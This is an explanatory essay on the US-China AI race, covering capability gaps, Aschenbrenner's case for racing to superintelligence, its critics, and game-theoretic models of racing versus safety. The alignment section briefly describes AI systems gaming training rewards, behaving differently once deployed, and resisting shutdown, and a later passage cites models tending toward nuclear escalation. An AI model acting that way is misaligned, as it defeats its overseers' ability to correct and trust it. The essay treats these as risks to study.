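# The US-China AI race: the argument for winning it, the danger of authoritarian AI, and the cost to safety

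## What is meant by an AI race between the United States and China

The AI race between the United States and China is the competition between the two countries, and between their companies, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and turn it into wealth and military power. In American politics the phrase often means a contest with a finish line that one side will cross first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI, and President Donald Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that the two countries are in such a contest yet, and think that one would be profoundly dangerous.

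Talk of a race tends to run three claims together:

1. The two states are racing, in that each government is pushing to get the most powerful AI before the other does.
2. It would be dangerous if an authoritarian state won.
3. Racing is the right response.

A person can believe any one of these without the others. Rendall and colleagues think it reasonable to fear that superintelligent AI could keep a totalitarian regime in power permanently, but they oppose racing because the United States might lose, the contest might start a war, and the winner might be unable to control what it had built. Someone else could be certain that China is racing as fast as it can and conclude only that negotiations are urgent. The danger of an authoritarian winner supports a policy of racing only if racing makes that outcome less likely, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

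It is not obvious that the two states are racing. Their companies certainly compete, releasing rival models every few weeks. But Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip sales to China, which is odd if it believes it is in a race.

### The basic terms

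*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by processing huge amounts of data on specialised chips, and the processing power this takes is usually called *compute*. For at least a decade, more data and more compute have produced steadily better models, so chips come up in nearly every argument about the race. A country's *lead* is usually measured as the number of months its rival needs to match its best model.

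*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some definitions are less demanding. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines it only as AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and a few people say that AGI, loosely defined, has already arrived. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. It could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research would help to build successors that are even better at it. People call this repeating process an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas would take time to get through procurement and production.

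If an intelligence explosion happened, a lead of a few months at the right moment might become a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological superiority large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Most examples in the literature concern nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, answers that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it is of much use. If the race does not end in a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months would bring money and some military edge, but not world dominance.

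*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because training rewards a system's behaviour but leaves the reasons for that behaviour largely unknown. A system can find an unintended way to earn the reward, or behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently once it is in use. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. This could happen if systems had goals that conflict with human ones and could resist a shutdown, even if they were neither malicious nor conscious. How likely this is remains an open question. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that AI with the wrong goals poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

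An *open-weight model* is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access.

### Two dilemmas

A *security dilemma* arises when what one state does to feel safer makes its rival less safe and prompts a response, even if neither wants conquest. Suppose that Washington starts a crash programme to build AGI only because it fears that Beijing has one. Beijing can see the data centres but not the motive, so it starts its own programme, which seems to confirm Washington's fear. Such fears are hard to calm with AI because its capabilities are hard to measure. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree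 about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI (officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons), but they think war would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

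The *prisoner's dilemma* comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. The table ranks each country's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore races either way, China reasons identically, and both end up with 2 when both could have had 3. Promises to hold back do not help, because each side gains by breaking them. The two sides can escape this result only if something, such as a penalty for cheating, changes how they rank the outcomes.

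But the table assumes that each country's favourite outcome is to race alone. Swap the two top ranks, so that each country puts mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 3, and the game changes. Now the best reply to restraint is restraint, and a country races only because it expects the other to. This is a *trust dilemma*, and good information about what the other side is doing may be enough to solve it. A government that thought the lone winner would probably lose control of its own superintelligence ought to rank the outcomes this way, and so would two states caught in a pure security dilemma, since all they want is to be safe. A disagreement about how hard alignment is can therefore turn into a disagreement about which game the two countries are playing. (Neither version is realistic. Companies build most of the systems, and restraint comes in degrees; the formal models in the literature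 are richer.)

### Arms race or technology race

Popular writing often compares AI competition between the United States and China to the American-Soviet nuclear arms race. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Their main reason is that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, with uses across the economy, while an arms race is a competition in weapons. A missile is valuable mainly in relation to the other side's missiles, so one state's gain is close to the other's loss. But if researchers in Shanghai use AI to find a new drug, this does no harm to people in Boston and may help them.

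The same scholars accept that a broader competition in AI could include an arms race in military AI, such as autonomous weapons or software that helps commanders choose targets, because there the technology is a weapon or part of one. They prefer to call the rest of the competition a "technology race". Stafford and colleagues, whose work is in the review, modelled such a race by combining the security dilemma of nuclear rivals with the features of a patent race, in which nobody knows how far off the invention is and the first to reach it gains most. Barnhart, also in the review, compares AI with the Space Race, in which prestige drove much of the spending.

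One objection to the term "arms race" is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. This is a good objection for today's AI, but it weakens as the AI being imagined becomes more powerful. Anyone who believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage believes, in effect, that a general-purpose technology will at some point become the most powerful weapon in existence, so for them the distinction matters only until then.

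### Where the two countries stood at the end of 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the most useful data series for comparing models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The comparison includes models only up to December 2025, so it leaves out a good deal that happened afterwards.

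Journalists often quote another number as if it were China's lag, namely the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Epoch AI put this at an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published that estimate in May and noted that it had been three months in an analysis of October 2025. (Months and points convert only roughly. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.)

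The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones and the lag of Chinese models behind American ones have lately been close because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later. But the two lags can change separately. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would vanish, but Chinese laboratories would be no better at training models. And if a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, as Alibaba has done with Qwen 4, that model counts when measuring the Chinese lag but not the open-weight lag.

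Two further estimates compare open and closed models on cyber tasks only. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the institute's cyber result as a gap in AI generally. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

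Percentage gaps are a worse guide than gaps in months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, described the gap in model performance as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on a test called LiveBench, down from 9% in May, with the Chinese company DeepSeek scoring 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Yet in late November the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, or 28% lower.

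These results differ because they come from different tests and different models, not because China fell that far behind in a few weeks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from all periods by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once most good models pass most of a test, their scores bunch together, however much the models differ on harder work. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

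The November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months as Washington tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. This projection starts from an estimate for open-weight models, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method. A growing lag is still plausible, and nine months would be well within the range that Epoch recorded before 2026. The evidence suggests that China was around four to seven months behind in the middle of the year and probably further behind by the end.

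The American advantage is much larger in chips. Tom's Hardware compares the Ascend 950DT, a forthcoming chip from China's Huawei, with the Rubin R200 from America's Nvidia. The Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion operations a second in a low-precision format, and the Nvidia chip performs 50 quadrillion when it runs a trained model. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and moves data in and out of it at about a fifth of the speed. This comparison doesn't account for how many chips each country can make or buy, and China could in principle make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

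The United States also leads in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the Chinese figure in Stanford's index. That figure covers only disclosed private investment, so it probably understates Chinese spending, some of which goes through the state. American developers produced 50 major models that year, and Chinese developers produced 30. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns leading, so a setback at one of them is little evidence of how China as a whole is doing.

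China leads on other measures. It received 97,206 of the 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and it publishes more AI papers than the United States, receives more citations, and installs more industrial robots. Such figures contribute to the impression that China is winning, which Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks is mostly wrong. She argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and that evaluations of the models have repeatedly shown China behind. When she asked in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

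## The argument that the United States must reach superintelligence first

Leopold Aschenbrenner does have an answer to the question that Qian asked in Washington. He thinks that the United States needs a lead of about two years, and he explains why in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner used to work on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security, according to Aalborg University, which assigns the chapter as required reading, and he went on to found an AI investment fund. Critics of racing often take him as their main opponent. His case comes down to five claims:

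1. Superintelligence is near.
2. Whoever gets it first will have a decisive advantage.
3. China can compete for it and would misuse it.
4. A country with a healthy lead can spend part of it on safety.
5. So the United States should race, and negotiate once it is clearly going to win.

Claims 1 to 3 explain why someone would want the United States to win. Claim 4 addresses Aschenbrenner's further belief that superintelligence could escape human control. He sees this danger as a reason to get ahead, because he argues that only a country well ahead of its rivals can risk slowing down.

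*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to speed up its own development and reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rival's. A country that limits chip sales to stay ahead of its rival, but takes its time and tests its own models carefully, is not racing in this sense, and most objections to racing do not apply to it.

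### Amodei, the Commission and the White House

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both phrases as examples of what would frighten Beijing. But as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes, Amodei's coalition would also offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support.

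Amodei calls this strategy the "entente", and others privately call it "crush China", according to Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, who thinks that it works against American security whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. (By 2026 Amodei was also calling on the industry to slow down.)

In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a new Manhattan Project to reach AGI, not superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think the difference matters, because a country might get most of the military benefit of AGI by spreading it through its economy, in which case it would lose little by getting AGI a few months late. A crash programme to be first makes sense mainly if AGI would soon turn into superintelligence. In December 2024 they saw little sign that the recommendation had changed military or industrial policy.

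In July 2025 the White House published an action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The administration's position seems to leave out claim 4. Rendall and colleagues find that it has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025, for instance, the Department of Government Efficiency tried to dismiss every probationary federal employee, a group that included most of the government's AI staff. Aschenbrenner's case depends on the government using its lead to work on safety when the time comes, but it is easy to adopt his conclusion without that part of his reasoning.

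### Near and decisive

Aschenbrenner gets his dates by extrapolating trends in effective compute. He counts orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, as Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Ten times the computing power running algorithms that are ten times as efficient would count as two orders of magnitude. According to an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he projected from these trends that AI could do any remote job by about 2027 and, after an intelligence explosion, would be vastly superhuman about a year later.

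This was early by the standards of the field. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they add that forecast timelines have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The critics mostly don't base their case on a later date. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, accept much of what advocates of racing predict but argue that racing would still be a mistake.

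Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and the American-led coalition had no advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He puts this down to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

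He also expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, or about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A one-year lead is worth ten years, and a four-month lead little more than three. For short leads, he therefore needs a different argument, that in a fast enough intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI whose hacking could shut down older militaries.

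Katzke and Futerman reply that an advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it arrives suddenly and defeats nuclear deterrence. If progress is gradual, other countries can keep up, or see what is coming and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the outcome depends on the gap between the two countries, not on who reaches a particular level first. They also point out that somebody has to manufacture the weapons, and that robotics has progressed slowly.

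Aschenbrenner would answer that robot factories will solve the manufacturing problem, and that a billion tireless AI scientists working on better drones and missile defences would be enough, without anything godlike. It is hard to see what could settle this in advance. But the faster the intelligence explosion he imagines, the more likely that nobody controls the result. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state has a decisive advantage only if it still controls the AI that provides it.

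### China as a competitor

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing whatever else it needed. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. His estimate for Chinese chips now looks too confident. Huawei's forthcoming chip trails Nvidia's by far more than a factor of two or three, though that comparison is per chip, not per dollar.

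The rest of the case is about theft. Better algorithms might soon give American laboratories as much advantage as a data centre ten or even 100 times larger would, but in his chapter on security Aschenbrenner says the leading laboratories treat protecting their secrets as an afterthought. He thinks a spy could pass on the key ideas in an hour's phone call. He also thinks China could steal the weights of an AI that does AI research, use them to start its own intelligence explosion, and finish first by taking less care over safety.

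If he is right about this, racing may be self-defeating, because when China can steal whatever American laboratories produce, faster American progress also brings a Chinese superintelligence closer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined operation by a major state. They say that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and that no quick fix is likely to get them to four or five within a few months. Aschenbrenner would accept nearly all of this. He wants the laboratories to lock down immediately, and would say that he supports racing only if security is good.

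Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race: war, loss of control and being overtaken. American talk of a race could make being overtaken more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's language of national survival helps to create the dangerous world it describes. If the Chinese government is not yet trying to build superintelligence, which people dispute, this would be an example of the security dilemma.

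Aschenbrenner replies that China will notice anyway, because trillion-dollar data centres are hard to miss. That seems plausible, but the timing matters, because a declared race would probably alarm Beijing sooner than a commercial boom might.

As for misuse, Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends. He relies on its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, and fears that superintelligence could make such rule permanent. Katzke and Futerman also prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, provided the United States stays a liberal democracy. They doubt it would remain one, since the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have as decisive an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners.

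### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner talks of "cashing in" part of the lead for safety. Developers might have to stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that their systems are safe, or put a large share of their compute into alignment research. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this but a two-month lead would not. China's lag has fallen between the two, ranging from about four to 14 months, so it makes sense to compare leads of four and 12 months.

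If the United States paused development for six months and China continued at its previous pace, a 12-month American lead would shrink to six months, while a four-month lead would leave the United States two months behind. The table shows how long American developers could pause before China caught up.

| What China does | 12-month lead | 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 12 months | 4 months |
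| Doubles its pace when the pause begins | 6 months | 2 months |
| Steals research worth three months | 9 months | 1 month |
| Steals the leading model itself | None | None |

If China doubled its pace, a six-month pause would use up a 12-month lead. A theft that gained China three months would take a quarter of a 12-month lead but three-quarters of a four-month one. The last row slightly overstates the loss, since China would still need time and chips to use a stolen model. Slowing down would also use up the lead. If American developers gave half their compute to alignment and their progress halved as a result, a 12-month lead would last 24 months and a four-month lead eight, assuming China kept to its old pace.

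These are upper limits, because the United States cannot use its whole lead for safety work. It must keep enough of the lead to dictate terms to China afterwards. If that takes six months, a country with a 12-month lead can stop for six months, and one with a four-month lead cannot stop at all. By Aschenbrenner's own Gulf War comparison, a six-month lead would be worth only about five years of ordinary military progress, so he is again relying on a very sudden intelligence explosion.

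Racing also reduces the time available for safety research before any pause begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. If superintelligence would take 24 months without a race and 12 months with one, a race with a four-month pause would take 16 months, which still gives safety researchers eight fewer months than they would have had without racing. They would need a 12-month pause to make up the difference.

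Proponents of racing have a good reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present fairly, that some months are more useful for alignment research than others. Research on weak models may not carry over to much stronger ones, and very capable AI could do much of the research itself. Four months of work with nearly superhuman systems might therefore be more useful than eight months with their predecessors. If so, the calculation in the last paragraph is misleading, and a short pause at the right moment could be the best use of the available time.

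But somebody has to decide to pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay below the level that developers know how to handle. Testing can show that a system is about to cross that level, but the warning is useless if developers cannot stop, and racing makes it harder to stop. Nobody knows exactly how large a lead is, either. A government that believed it was 12 months ahead, but was really four months ahead, would fall behind if it paused for six.

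Like alignment, political safeguards take time. A perfectly obedient AI could still obey a would-be dictator, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that technical progress can do much to speed up the laws and political agreements that might prevent this.

### The danger of war

Katzke and Futerman think that a large lead is dangerous in itself. If China believes claim 2 as firmly as Aschenbrenner does, it will see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and may attack the project before it succeeds. They can think of only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

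- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States keeps its project secret. This is unlikely to work, because the data centres, the electricity they use and the movements of researchers would give it away.
- China thinks that it has a good chance of winning. In that case the race is close, and there is no lead to spend on safety.

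Theft makes the dilemma worse. China can keep up without fighting as long as it can steal American work, so security that stops the theft makes an attack more tempting. The comfortable lead that claim 4 requires is therefore also the kind most likely to provoke a war.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, and he partly admits it. He expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", at least at the beginning, and wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. Rendall and colleagues themselves offer his best defence, which is that officials who doubt superintelligence will not risk a nuclear war to stop it. But a Chinese government with such doubts would probably not race for it either.

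A war could also start without anyone deciding to bomb a data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in fighting.

In "Racing toward clarity", a chapter in a 2025 volume from the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could instead make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her, among others, on the possibility that AGI would be less prone than people to the biases and emotions that cause governments to misjudge one another. AGI might also help governments monitor arms control agreements. If so, delaying AGI would leave rivals without this help for longer.

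However, these benefits come only once a country has AGI, and the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe comes before then. Going faster would make the dangerous period shorter but probably also more frightening. AI advisers may not give calm advice, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite experiments from 2024 in which Rivera and colleagues found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in the language models of the time. Newer models might do better, but Kreps's argument holds only if they are reliably better than people before the crisis comes.

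### Whether restraint can pay

A country might accept a risk of losing control of superintelligence if the alternative looked worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which the United States considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

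The result depends on treating human extinction as no worse than Chinese dominance. If losing control is instead *k* times as bad as Chinese dominance, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, then the expected harm is 0.1*k* from going ahead and 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1*k*) from holding back. Holding back is better whenever *k* is more than 2.25. Even a government that thinks the two outcomes equally bad would do better to hold back if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

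Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a country should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine. With these numbers, even rather poor verification would be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one in two. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much better mutual restraint would be than a race, which game theory cannot settle.

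Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoffs from racing to allow for the dangers of a race and for doubts about the decisive advantage. Each country now gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the other country will race.

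So their case depends on a further claim, that American restraint would make China less likely to race. Suppose China would race with probability *r* if the United States raced and probability *h* if it held back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2*r* and restraint is worth 3 − 3*h*, so restraint is better only if *h* is less than two-thirds of *r*. If China were 90% likely to race against a racing United States, American restraint would have to reduce that to below 60%. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, and other numbers could raise or lower this threshold. Restraint could plausibly have that much effect if it came with inspections and penalties for cheating. Unilateral restraint seems less likely to be enough.

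### The deal at the end

Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty is "fanciful". Nuclear arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building some more. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence is enough, a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage. He would rather wait until the United States is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with military power.

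Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. The United States would have to win without provoking a war, and then either intimidate China into accepting the rules or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care about the rules once it had won. China would be relying on a promise from a country that had just become strong enough to break it without consequences.

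Aschenbrenner would say that by then China would have no better option. But Chinese leaders could foresee this years in advance, while they still had other options, including racing harder and attacking. He distrusts a treaty because the temptation to cheat would be too great, which is an equally good reason for China to distrust the winner.

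## What models and an experiment say about racing and safety

Critics of racing say that competition makes developers take fewer precautions. Researchers have modeled this claim mathematically since 2013, and in 2026 two researchers tested a version of it in an experiment with online volunteers. The models are useful for showing what someone has to assume to reach a given conclusion. They cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do, because nobody knows the true values of most of the quantities in them.

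### Enmity and the size of the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later models start from it.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

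A team gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 0 in a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 thinks a rival's safe win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

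Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. It therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
- If it overtakes, it gets just under *s* − Δ.

The follower is indifferent when (1 − *e*)*s* = *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the follower would cut its own precautions and overtake. So the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

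With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. A larger lead also helps, as Aschenbrenner would expect. But when enmity is 1, doubling the lead to 0.4 still leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

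Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation. If the United States is ahead, how cautious it can be depends on how much China would mind an American victory. Anything that makes that victory look worse to Beijing, such as talk of global dominance, reduces American caution in this model, even if the American lead stays the same.

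A believable promise to share the benefits would make disaster less likely. Bova and colleagues model such a promise as a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies pledge in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the companies pledge half, and mind the donations half as much as they would mind a rival's win. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the pledge lowers the effective enmity to about 0.22 and the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%.

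This supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both want to offer other countries a share of the benefits. But the promise only works if the follower believes it while still deciding how careful to be, and Aschenbrenner would wait to make China his offer until the United States is clearly going to win. Bova and colleagues also mention the worry that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings and break its pledge.

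### More teams and more information

The example above assumes a fixed lead. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 2 and enmity set to 1.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
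|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. If two teams know nothing about their capabilities, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to cut. One team among five would win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose from cutting safety and just as much to gain.

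More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. In this example, two teams that don't know where they stand are completely safe. Once they know, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front, while a leader far ahead stays as safe as it was without the information.

There are exceptions. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

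The result does not justify secrecy between the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. The result also depends on the teams choosing their safety levels only once. In the model, a team that learns how close its rival is can cut corners, but it cannot offer to slow down if the rival does, or check whether the rival keeps its side of the bargain.

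### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, think that governments make cruder choices than this. In their model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a pausing state wins, there is none. (A pausing state can still win, so a pause here means slow and perfectly safe development.)

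The two states' choices depend mainly on three things: the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, and *C*, the harm from losing control. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss in a winner-takes-all race is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −*C*.

Their appendix gives formulas for the values of *C* at which a state changes its mind. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with luck playing only a modest part in who wins (their σ is 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, but each of those wins is worth only 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing alone is therefore better if

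0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) > 0.5,

which is true when *C* is below about 1.6. A state that thinks catastrophe worse than this would rather pause, provided that the other state pauses too.

Pausing is much harder to justify if the other state is racing. When both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. When one pauses, the chance is still about 12%, because the racing state will probably win. The pausing state gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three percentage points, which it would do only if *C* were above 8.9.

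Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each does best by copying the other. This changes when one state leads. The table compares equal states with a case in which one leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing while the other pauses.

| What is stable | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
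| Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

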